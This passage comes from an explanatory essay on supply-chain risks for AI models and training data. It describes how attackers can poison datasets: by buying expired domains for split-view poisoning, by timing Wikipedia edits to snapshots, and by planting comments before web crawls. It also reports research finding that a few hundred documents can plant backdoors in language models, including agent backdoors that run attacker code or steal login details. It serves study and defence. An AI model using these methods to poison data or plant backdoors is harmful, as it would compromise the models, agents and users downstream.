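Wheeler's defence is much harder to apply to models, because repeating the training rarely gives the same weights. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can affect the total. For example, a calculator that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101 after rounding. Training hardware splits large sums among many processors, which may not finish in the same order each time. The rounding differences are tiny, but they accumulate because each training step starts from the result of the last one.

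Cesarano and Monperrus call training inherently non-reproducible. That is probably too strong for small runs on one machine, where developers can fix the random choices and the order of operations, but it fairly describes most large runs. If someone repeats a large run and gets weights with a different hash, they can't tell whether the publisher tampered with the original weights or the two runs rounded differently.

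Even exact repetition would show only that certain data and code produced the weights. If an attacker had poisoned the data, the repeat run would produce the same backdoor. Wheeler's test is useful because people can then read the compiler's source and see what it does, but nobody can read trillions of words of training data and work out how a model will behave.

### The two supply chains compared

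| | Software package | Published model |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of reuse | Code with a name and version number | Weights, with settings and vocabulary files |
| Readable source | Often public, and explains what the program does | None for the weights; training data are often private and do not reveal behaviour reliably |
| Rebuilding from source | Usually cheap, and exact if the build is reproducible | Expensive for large models, and rarely exact |
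| Comparing versions | Line by line in the source | By testing, since most of the weights may differ |
| Tracing ancestry | Dependency lists and lock files | Voluntary records, often incomplete, sometimes with several parents |
| Notifying users | Public notices that users can compare with their lock files | Warnings on the model's page, which may not reach users of copies or derived models |
| Repairing a flaw | Correct the code and release a patch | Retrain or train further, test again, and replace derived models |

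Fine-tuning usually changes a large share of a model's weights slightly, which changes the file's hash. Someone who knows the hash of a harmful model can therefore find exact copies, but not fine-tuned or compressed versions that may behave the same way. Recompiling a program also changes its hash, but a security notice can still list the faulty package by name and version.

Some developers publish only an adapter, a small file of adjustments that leaves the base model's weights unchanged. This makes the base model easier to check, since its hash stays the same. But Cesarano and Monperrus point out that an adapter needs the exact base model it was trained on, and that no standard tool enforces the match as a package installer would. With the wrong base model, the app may keep running but give worse answers.

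Developers often don't keep a clear list of the models they use. Yasmin and colleagues examined 401 open-source projects that relied on pretrained models for their main functions. More than half (52.6%) used several models, and only 21.2% documented their models anywhere outside the code. Other information was scattered among programs, settings files and descriptions, with little control over versions. A developer warned about a model might have to search the whole project to learn whether it was affected.

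Tracing a flaw is even harder when it is in a dataset. After finding illegal images in LAION-5B, the Stanford researchers recommended withdrawing the models trained on it where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus note that nobody could automate this, because no software linked the dataset to those models.

The comparison is probably weakest for repair. PyTorch could replace a package because the malicious code was in one identifiable place. If the gardening model has learned to recommend marigolds whenever a prompt contains "blue wheelbarrow", that rule may be spread over many weights that also help the model answer ordinary questions, so the company can't delete it like a line of code. The company could remove the poisoned examples and fine-tune the laboratory's original weights again, which would take fairly little computation. The hobbyist would then have to compress the new model, and the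 developer would have to download it.

If the flaw came from the laboratory's pretraining data, removing it in the same way would mean repeating the most expensive stage of training. The laboratory could instead train the existing model further to suppress the behaviour, but without knowing the trigger, it would struggle to confirm that this had worked.

### Whether models need the same protections as packages

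Nguyen and colleagues report that Meiklejohn and colleagues see the supply-chain problems of software and models as analogous, and propose extending established software measures to models by signing them and attaching verifiable records of how they were made. Nguyen and colleagues also cite research showing that projects built on language models often depend on packages with known vulnerabilities.

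Recent attacks support the case for these measures. Early in 2026, attackers used a compromised dependency to publish a malicious release of LiteLLM, a library for connecting applications to language models. Cesarano and Monperrus report that the release stole cloud passwords and login keys. As with torchtriton, the attackers did not need to alter a model. A developer who worries about backdoored weights but installs unpinned packages leaves attackers an easier way in. Nguyen and colleagues found that developers still use thousands of flagged models, which suggests that better notices would also help.

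Cesarano and Monperrus argue that these measures are not enough, because they don't establish how a trained model behaves. If an attacker took control of a laboratory's training computers and added a backdoor to a model, the laboratory's systems could still sign the model and produce a valid record of its training, since they did make it. The malicious LiteLLM release similarly came out of a legitimate build system. With ordinary software, an outsider might catch this by rebuilding the program from clean source and comparing the files, but retraining a large model doesn't give such a clear result.

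Both arguments seem right, because they concern different claims about a download. The software measures help ensure that a file is intact, comes from its stated source and is safe to open, but they do not help with what a dataset contains or how a model behaves.

Cesarano and Monperrus suggest using the software checks wherever a step can be repeated exactly, and relying on records only for the training. Cleaning data, converting files and compressing models can often give the same output from the same input. In the gardening example, anyone could take the company's model, run the hobbyist's compression tool with the same version and settings, and compare hashes. A match would show that the hobbyist had not tampered with the model, and one person could run this check for everyone who downloads the compressed copy. The check would not cover the laboratory's or the company's training.

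## Altering a public dataset between publication and download

A software installer with a lock file rejects a package that has changed since the developer chose it. For years, people who downloaded large image datasets had no such protection, even though the images came from millions of websites that the datasets' publishers did not control. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an outsider could exploit this. Hundreds of earlier papers on data poisoning had assumed that an attacker could already alter the training data, and studied the consequences. Carlini and colleagues asked whether an attacker could get chosen data into a real dataset at all, and found two inexpensive ways to do it without inside help.

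### Links that outlive their websites

The publisher of a link-list dataset such as LAION-5B visits each address once, at collection time, and decides whether the image belongs in the dataset. The publisher usually doesn't share the images themselves because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, so users may download them years later and train on whatever the websites send at that point.

Suppose a gardening club's website has a photograph of its prize tomatoes, and a dataset lists the photograph's address with the caption "ripe tomatoes in a greenhouse". The club rents its domain name, the part of the address that identifies the site. If the club stops paying, anyone can buy the name and put a different picture at the same address. The row in the dataset doesn't change, but people who download the images after that get the buyer's picture with the original caption. Carlini and colleagues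 call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's publisher and its users see different things at the same address.

The buyer can't edit captions or add rows, but doesn't need to guess when people will download the dataset, because everyone who downloads it after the purchase gets the new picture.

Carlini and colleagues measured how much of each dataset was for sale by looking up every domain in ten datasets. They ran the lookups from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. They left out names that speculators were holding for resale, because these are slow and expensive to buy. They later added three datasets released in 2023. The table shows seven of the thirteen, and the figures in its last two columns are minimums.

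| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| CC3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 0.09% | 0.01% | not measured |

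An attacker with $1,000 could have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in each of the thirteen datasets, and at least 0.61% in the most exposed one. Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are exposed too. COYO-700M came out during the research, and on its release day an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of it for less than $1,000. Its publisher had taken nearly a year to collect the links, so some of the early ones had expired before the list was released.

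Small shares are very cheap. At July 2023 prices, 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, cost $60 for a year.

The attack matters mainly if people are still downloading the images, so Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of the original ten datasets and logged the requests, about 15 million a month. Most of the visitors may not have been downloading a dataset, so the team counted a visitor only if it requested at least 90% of a dataset's addresses on the six domains, including at least one on each, and if at least half of its requests to the team's domains were for images in that dataset. By this measure, people downloaded the datasets more than 800 times in six months. The true number is probably higher, because the measure missed anyone who split a download among several computers or wanted only part of a dataset.

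The team's server answered every image request with "not found", so nobody received an altered picture. Carlini (2023) told recent downloaders "you have trusted me not to poison you" in the slides for *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*.

### What 1,000 images did to a model

An attacker who can't change captions can still choose which ones to exploit by buying the domains that host their images. Carlini and colleagues tested this on their own copy of LAION-400M with CLIP, a kind of model that turns pictures and texts into lists of numbers. Training brings the numbers for each picture closer to those for its caption, and the trained model labels a picture with the text whose numbers are closest.

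The researchers picked ten labels, such as "apple". For each, they found 1,000 rows with that word in the caption and an image on a cheap domain that was for sale. They replaced those images with copies of one unrelated picture, so that the model would be trained repeatedly on that picture with captions about apples. They also chose ten harmless pictures and put each in place of 1,000 images whose captions LAION had marked unsafe, so that Stable Diffusion's safety filter would flag the harmless pictures as sexual or otherwise unsuitable. The domains for each goal cost no more than $1,000 in total.

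The 1,000 images for one target made up about 0.00025% of the dataset. After one training run with all twenty targets, the model gave the attacker's label to 60% of the first ten pictures, and the filter wrongly flagged at least 90% of the second ten.

These percentages are rough because they come from so few targets and only one run. The attack also affects only pictures the attacker chose beforehand, which makes it narrower than a backdoor that works on any image containing a trigger. As in the blue wheelbarrow example, it succeeds with so little data because nearly every copy of the picture in the dataset comes from the attacker.

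### The search for real attacks

Expired domains had been for sale for years, so someone might already have used them to alter a dataset. Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for domains that had changed hands since the dataset's release and now served different images. They found no attack in either.

The researchers had the original images for CC3M and checked every domain in it with more than ten images. One matched the pattern, but its buyer was a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement. Two more matched when the researchers compared cryptographic hashes, but their owners had only let the registration lapse temporarily and saved the images in a new format.

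LAION-400M was harder to search because the original images no longer existed and the team had only the numbers a CLIP model had computed from them. They compared these numbers with two later downloads and found that about 183 million images, nearly half the dataset, had changed by August 2022. They examined a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains with changed images, including the 700 with the most changes, and found none that looked malicious.

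This is fairly good evidence that nobody had bought up expired domains on a large scale to poison these two datasets, but weaker evidence against small attacks. An attacker who needed only 1,000 images could have spread them over domains that the LAION-400M sample missed, and one who broke into a website instead of buying its domain would not have matched the pattern. A few malicious changes would also be easy to overlook among so many innocent ones.

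### What hashes cost

Publishers can guard against this as lock files do, by recording a hash of each image at collection time and listing it in the dataset. The download program then discards any image that doesn't match its hash. A new owner of the gardening club's domain could still send a different picture, but users who checked the hashes wouldn't train on it.

Six of the datasets now come with such hashes: CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and three parts of LAION-5B. Carlini and colleagues also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made roughly three quarters of the requests to their domains, but it protects only people who turn it on. Two older datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, already had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each could verify them. The three datasets added in 2023 had no hashes, although they came out after the first version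 of the paper.

Users have a reason to leave hash checking off, because it discards many images that are probably harmless. CC3M originally had 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most changes to the other 1.8 million were probably harmless, since websites often resize or compress their pictures. A user who requires matching hashes therefore keeps a third of the original dataset and discards about 62% of what is still available. An attacker could buy at least 0.08% of CC3M, or about 2,600 images, for $1,000, and excluding those images this way means discarding about 1.8 million others.

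Perceptual hashes, which COYO-700M includes, stay the same when a picture changes only slightly, so checking downloads against them would avoid discarding many harmless images. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so the check mainly catches accidental changes.

Reviewers for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, where the paper appeared, objected that the attack reveals no new flaw because it works only where standard protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues answered that every large dataset of the past decade lacked that protection. The reviewers were right that hashes are an old remedy, but users of datasets without them are still exposed. The CC3M figures also suggest that carelessness was not the only reason hashes were missing. Software packages are supposed to stay the same after release, so a strict check causes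 their users almost no trouble, but websites change all the time, so the same check would also reject harmless changes.

### Wikipedia's predictable snapshots

The other attack targets snapshot datasets, which contain the text itself, so the attacker has to change a web page before the dataset's creators copy it. Wikipedia is an attractive target because anyone can edit it, but volunteers undo most vandalism quickly. A malicious edit made at a random time will probably be gone before anyone copies the page.

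Wikipedia offers regular snapshots, known as dumps, and does not allow people to crawl the live site for training data. In 2022, it copied the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked in parallel, each going through its share of the articles in numerical order, and the job took nearly a day. An attacker who knew when a program would reach an article could edit it just before. Volunteers might revert the edit an hour later, but the snapshot would keep it permanently. Carlini and colleagues call this attack frontrunning.

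Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, published the start time of each snapshot, and the programs that copied the articles ran at a steady pace. So if a program copied the article on tomato blight 7 hours and 10 minutes into one snapshot, it would probably copy it about 7 hours and 10 minutes into the next.

The snapshots did not record when the program copied each article, but an attacker could work it out from the public record of edits. For example, if the snapshot includes a 07:02 edit to the blight article, the program must have copied the article after 07:02. If the snapshot lacks a 07:20 edit to an article slightly later in the same queue, the program had copied that article, and therefore the blight article, before 07:20. Using many such clues and allowing for the error in predicting the next snapshot, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could come within an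 hour of the right moment on average.

They then measured how quickly volunteers undo edits. In 18 months of English Wikipedia's history, about 32% of the reversals they identified came more than an hour after the edit.

A malicious edit fails if it comes after the program has copied the article, or so early that someone reverts it first. For each article, the team counted an edit as a failure if it might have come too late. Otherwise, they used the probability that nobody would have reverted it by the latest time the program could have copied the article. They averaged the results over all articles and tried different margins between the edit and the predicted copying time. With the best margin, 6.5% of malicious edits would have entered the snapshot.

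The 6.5% figure is conservative because it allows only one attempt per article and uses the copying times least favourable to an attacker. A determined attacker could try again at every snapshot. But the team also chose the best margin with hindsight and ignored the limits and bans that Wikipedia imposes on people who make many bad edits, so nobody could realistically have poisoned 6.5% of the encyclopedia. The figure is more useful as a rough estimate of the chance that one well-timed edit gets into a snapshot. The team did not test it with real edits, which would have harmed Wikipedia.

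Of 35 other language editions, 22 were estimated to be easier to poison than the English one. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so it is easier to predict when each article will be copied.

### Delays, random order and Wikimedia's new exports

Carlini and colleagues proposed two ways to protect snapshots. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order over 24 hours. Volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to reverse a bad edit, so one made at an arbitrary time that day would have about a 10% chance of being live when Wikipedia copied the article. Alternatively, Wikipedia could take a snapshot, wait a day, and apply any reversals trusted editors had made in the meantime before publishing it. The team estimated that editors catch 50% of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting would cut the share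 that rema​in from 50% to 10%.

Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. It has since changed its snapshots, apparently for other reasons. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a page on the organisation's public task tracker, records a January 2026 decision to introduce new export files and stop the mid-month snapshots. Staff said they recommended the new files because they were more stable, and did not mention poisoning.

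The change leaves an attacker with 12 opportunities a year instead of 24. It may also make the old timing method less useful, because the new exports draw on a table of current article versions that Wikimedia updates once a day (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*, 2025). The 6.5% estimate therefore can't be applied to them directly. But the schedule is still public, the plans add no waiting period for reversals, and Wikimedia has no plans to retire the older file of just the articles and a few related pages.

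The new exports come with SHA-256 hashes, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025). Like any published hashes, they would not reveal a false sentence that was already in the article when it was copied.

### Planting text before the crawl

Wikipedia also makes up less of the training data than it once did. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, a language model from 2018, but only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent pretraining dataset. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 97% of Dolma 3's documents, and all of those in two other large datasets, DCLM and FineWeb, come from Common Crawl. This public archive releases a new copy of a large part of the web about once a month. The three datasets contain the collected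 text itself, so an attacker has to plant text before the crawler visits.

Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for someone who posts comments on other people's websites. They multiplied three numbers:

- 3.4% of 181,857 pages sampled from Common Crawl had a comment system they could recognise;
- 71.9% of comments planted on such pages survived the conversion from web page to plain text;
- 5.5% of the resulting documents passed Dolma 3's filters for format, language and quality.

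The result is about 0.13%. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners have found that 250 documents can be enough to poison a language model. At odds of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get that many into the dataset. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post somewhat more than 6,000 comments, which an automated program could do.

The estimate probably overstates what an attacker could achieve. Graf and colleagues swapped comments in stored copies of pages rather than posting them online. On a live site, the attacker may need an account, a moderator may delete the comment, and the crawler may not come back. Still, the filters removed planted text only slightly more often than ordinary comments, 7.2% of which passed.

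The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publishes propaganda in enormous quantities, also provides evidence from outside the laboratory. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found 37 articles from the network's English-language site in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site lists all its pages, which makes them easy for crawlers to find. DFRLab considers it almost certain that the network aims to influence language models.

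It is much less clear whether models have learned from the Pravda articles. DFRLab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentences of known articles to see whether it would continue them word for word. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so the test could not settle the question. The model did reproduce a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT almost exactly. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. This strongly suggests the article was in the training data, though RT may have written it only for human readers.

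The model could not reproduce articles from another Russian operation's site, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. DFRLab concluded that a page in the archive does not necessarily end up in a model's training data. That is true, but the test is weak evidence of whether these pages did, because models usually can't reproduce most of the text they were trained on.

Planted text sometimes fails to get into a dataset for ordinary technical reasons. A group of pro-Chinese websites uses scripts that run in the reader's browser to load its articles. Common Crawl doesn't run scripts, so it saved the pages without the articles. Graf and colleagues ruled out online advertisements as a way to plant text for much the same reason.

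Some people plant bad text openly, as a protest against AI companies. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, studied tools that website owners use against crawlers. Tarpits trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages, mainly to waste its time. A service called Poison Fountain supplies text and computer code that look normal but contain deliberate errors, which website owners can serve to crawlers in place of their real pages. They found 564 different documents from such tools in Common Crawl, and one tarpit page in FineWeb.

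One page in a dataset of that size is unlikely to affect a model. It is more worrying that the filters Zhang and colleagues tested check whether a document is well formed but not whether it is true. The researchers reviewed 322 samples from Poison Fountain by hand and found errors in 68% of them. They then ran its code through the public filters used for StarCoder2, a dataset and model for programming. The filters kept 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. Only 16.4% of tarpit pages passed at first, but a small change in punctuation raised that to 91.9%.

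Accurate edits, unlike false ones, give editors nothing to correct. *Small edits, large models*, a 2026 paper from the research group Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, examines how a group of volunteers who add material about animal welfare to Wikipedia influences language models. The paper reports that the edits were factual, followed Wikipedia's rules and survived normal review. A delay before each snapshot would not remove them, and arguably should not. But they can change the balance of a model's training text on a subject, which makes it hard to distinguish editing from poisoning.

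All of these efforts target training data. Planting text for chatbots that search the web is quicker, because the text only has to appear in search results. Stoner got several chatbots to repeat an invented title this way. A search service can block the site as soon as someone notices, but a dataset team can't remove a page from a model that has already learned from it.

### A publisher that alters its own data

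Both of Carlini and colleagues' remedies assume that the publisher is honest. Stack Exchange, which runs the programming site Stack Overflow and many other question-and-answer sites, regularly releases copies of its users' posts, which are popular as training data. In the thread *fabricated data in posts xml for multiple all data dumps*, users reported posts in these files that nobody seemed to have written. One discussed "SQL Server 2027", a nonexistent version of a database program, and another gave an address containing the word "trap".

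The volunteer who uploaded *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31* to the Internet Archive wrote that Stack Exchange had been adding watermarks or poisoned data since the June 2025 release, though apparently not to the December one. A watermark here is text that lets the company recognise its data if someone else uses it. Volunteers have compiled a list of the known additions so that users can filter them out.

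Comparing hashes would not have revealed the invented posts, and the published hashes may be unreliable. According to a dataset card on Hugging Face, the company quietly changed them after release. If that is right, a perfect copy of the original files could fail the check, and a later, altered copy could pass it.

Carlini and colleagues suggested a public log of every address, caption and hash in a dataset, modelled on the existing logs of website security certificates. A publisher who replaced a hash or gave different lists to different users would then leave a trace. The log would not have exposed the invented posts, which users found by reading the files.

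## How much poisoned data is enough, and whether later training removes it

An attacker can get text into a public dataset, for example by buying an expired domain, but the text affects the finished model only if a laboratory trains on it, the model learns from it, and the effect lasts through post-training. Researchers long assumed that an attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which made very large datasets look fairly safe.

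Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) made this assumption in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and supposed that an attacker had written 0.1% of those tokens. They thought this was practical because Wikipedia made up 4.3% of their source dataset, and Carlini and colleagues had estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia. Together, these figures imply that an attacker could alter nearly 0.3% of the dataset, though nobody could realistically have altered 6.5% of Wikipedia.

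If an attack's success depends on the percentage of poisoned data, attacks get harder as datasets grow. Poisoning 0.1% of a dataset takes about 7,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each if the dataset has 12 billion tokens, and about 155,000 if it has 260 billion.

### Gibberish from 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed while the models and datasets grew. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using a computing budget well. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, making eight combinations of model and dataset. They tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents for each combination and ran each version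 with three random seeds, for 72 runs in all.

Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. The team chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model can follow instructions.

The team measured the attack's success using perplexity, which describes how unpredictable a text is. If a model gives each token a probability of about 1 in 20, the text has a perplexity of about 20. The team had each model continue 300 test passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a success, because the text was then noticeably garbled. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the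 end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.

The training records suggest why. Charts published by Anthropic, which took part in the study, show that the two largest models produced normal text after the trigger until they had trained on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents. Perplexity then climbed steeply. A run with only 100 poisoned documents ended before that point. The smallest model needed roughly 150 to 250, so the number required is "near-constant" across model sizes rather than exactly the same.

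The 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the smallest model and about 0.00016% of the 260 billion used to train the largest. The attack worked on both, although the poison was about 22 times more diluted in the larger dataset.

A likely reason is that, as with the blue wheelbarrow, adding clean data gives the model no evidence against the planted pattern. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution. Their main experiment can't fully separate these explanations because the larger models also had larger datasets. Only the two smaller model sizes show the effect of data alone, over a fourfold range.

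Souly and colleagues caution that they tested a narrow set of backdoors, did not show that any of them survives realistic post-training, and left open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data. The range of scale is also limited, since a model trained on 10 trillion tokens would use about 38 times as much data as the largest one in the study.

### Where the count matters and where the percentage does

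The same team found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the backdoor. They summarised the results with a formula in which *n* is the size of the dataset and *k* the number of poisoned examples:

success rate ≈ 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*k*)

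As *k* rises, 0.86^*k* shrinks towards zero, and the size of the dataset matters less. With 30 poisoned examples, the formula gives a success rate of about 80% in a dataset of 1,000 and 76% in a dataset of 100,000. The formula describes only these experiments, and the team warns that other formulas would fit the results too.

The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. When the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, they needed 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success at the lowest learning rate they tried, but only 20 at a rate 16 times higher.

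Backdoors that make an agent take an action seem to need more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights to send a user's login details to an attacker once the date reached a chosen year. Across 161 training runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted a run as successful if the backdoor worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with 750 or fewer poisoned examples succeeded, even when 750 made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

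Near that boundary, the result depended largely on chance. Four runs used the same data and reached almost the same training loss, the usual measure of how well training has gone, but their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A developer could not have told from the loss how high the success rate was.

The percentage of poisoned examples did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 successful backdoors activated on at most 2% of requests that lacked the trigger. When poisoned examples were the majority, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. The clean examples apparently taught the model not to misbehave when the trigger was absent. An attacker who adds far too much poison may therefore produce a model whose backdoor shows up in ordinary testing.

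Some results from Graf and colleagues also fit the view that the amount of poisoned data matters more than its percentage. They pretrained small models on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, then tested which company each model preferred. With 0.001% of the tokens poisoned, the preference shifted by 3.0 percentage points in a model with 65 million weights and by 11.2 points in one with 1.3 billion. Each model was trained on about 40 tokens per weight, so the smallest model received about 26,000 poisoned tokens and the largest about 520,000. The larger model may also have learned more from each poisoned token.

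Clean data do counteract the poison when an attacker wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that poisoning raised a model's perplexity on clean text according to a power law, roughly *C* × *ε*^*a*, where *ε* is the poisoned share of the data and *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the results.

The simplest theory predicts that the exponent *a* is 2. Training on clean data leaves a model near a smooth minimum of the loss, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. A little poison shifts the weights in proportion to *ε*, and the loss rises with the square of that shift, so halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which Halder and colleagues attribute to rare, extreme examples that account for much of what a model learns.

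In the simplified model, *q* describes how rare such examples are. The exponent is *q*/(*q* + 2) when the number of quantities to learn grows in step with the data, and 2 − 2/*q* when data are plentiful. If *q* is 4, these are 2/3 and 3/2, so cutting the poisoned share a thousandfold would cut the damage by a factor of 100 in the first case and about 32,000 in the second. Either way, large datasets give some protection against this kind of attack. The fitted values changed with model size and training time, so they aren't a universal rule.

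### A harmful command in an agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more harmful behaviour and followed it from pretraining to a finished agent. They trained three models from scratch using the design of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights. They trained each on 100 billion tokens, mostly from the public dataset FineWeb. They then used clean data to train the models as command-line agents, which carry out requests by issuing text commands to a computer.

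In this post-training, the models learned first from worked examples, then from pairs of better and worse answers (a method called direct preference optimisation, or DPO), and finally by practising tasks that a program could mark automatically.

The backdoor made the agent issue a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could change that program at any time without modifying the model again. One trigger was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was an ordinary-looking type of file path containing a company's name, which could appear in a user's own request. The attack worked far better when the poisoned documents were ordinary prose linking the trigger to the command than when they imitated conversations with an agent.

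The table shows the success rates after all three stages when 0.1% of the pretraining tokens were poisoned. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Model size | File path, at least 1 success in 32 tries | File path, single try | Rare characters, at least 1 success in 32 tries | Rare characters, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
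| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The team gave each agent about 1,000 requests, 32 times each, and counted a request as a success if the agent issued the harmful command at least once. They argue that this measure suits a deployed agent because an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once. The single-try rate is a better guide for someone making one request. For the largest model, that rate is 50.9%, compared with 92.7% over 32 tries.

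The two measures also show that success was unevenly spread across requests. If every request with the rare characters had a 1.8% chance of success on each try, about 44% of them would have succeeded at least once in 32 tries, but only 10.5% did. The backdoor evidently worked fairly often on a few requests and never on most of the others.

Ordinary tests did not reveal any of this. After pretraining, the poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, and the clean one scored 58.3%. On 300 command-line tasks after post-training, the poisoned models chose the right first word 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model. None of the finished agents issued the harmful command on those tasks. On the rare-character requests with the trigger removed, they issued it in at most 0.06% of tries.

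Because a rate of 0.1% requires the attacker to supply 100 million tokens, Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts with the largest model and the rare characters. At 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens in 2,500 documents, the attack still worked occasionally but was very unreliable. The agent issued the command at least once on 1.4% of requests, and the single-try rate was 0.07%, or about 22 of 32,000 tries.

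### What the two experiments say about a frontier model

Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents in five combinations of model size and trigger, and the success rate was zero in all five. This is consistent with Souly and colleagues' findings. Their attack only had to make the model produce gibberish, and almost any nonsense counts, whereas the agent in Hu and colleagues' tests had to reproduce one particular command. Souly and colleagues also measured their main result during pretraining, while Hu and colleagues report what remained after three further stages of training.

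The documents also differed in length. Those in Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, while the poisoning rates that Hu and colleagues report imply about 200 for theirs. Hu and colleagues' 250 documents therefore held about 50,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues' 250 held roughly eight times as many, about the same as Hu and colleagues' 2,500. Neither study shows whether the number of documents or the amount of text matters more, so a document count alone doesn't fully describe an attack.

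Hu and colleagues' smaller runs can't settle whether the number or the percentage of poisoned documents matters for their backdoor. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare characters, the success rate in 32 tries was 20.8% for the model with 1.7 billion weights, trained on 40 billion tokens in this test, and 0.8% for the model with 4 billion weights, trained on 100 billion. Dilution could explain the gap, but so could chance, because the team ran each test only once. When they trained the middle-sized model on about ten times as many poisoned documents in 100 billion tokens, its success rate ranged from 0.3% to 9.4% across three runs.

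The effect of model size at the 0.1% rate is better supported, since the average success rate rose with size for both triggers and all the models were trained on the same amount of data. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but acknowledge that confirming this would require much larger training runs. The largest model they trained has 4 billion weights and gave exactly the expected command on only about 12% of the ordinary tasks, so it is far less capable than the agents people use now.

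*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) combines many experiments of this kind into a larger attack scenario without assuming that a success rate measured in one applies to another. That caution seems right here. The studies make it unsafe to assume that a huge dataset dilutes poisoned data enough to make it harmless, but neither establishes how many documents are needed to plant a harmful backdoor in a frontier model.

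### What clean training removes

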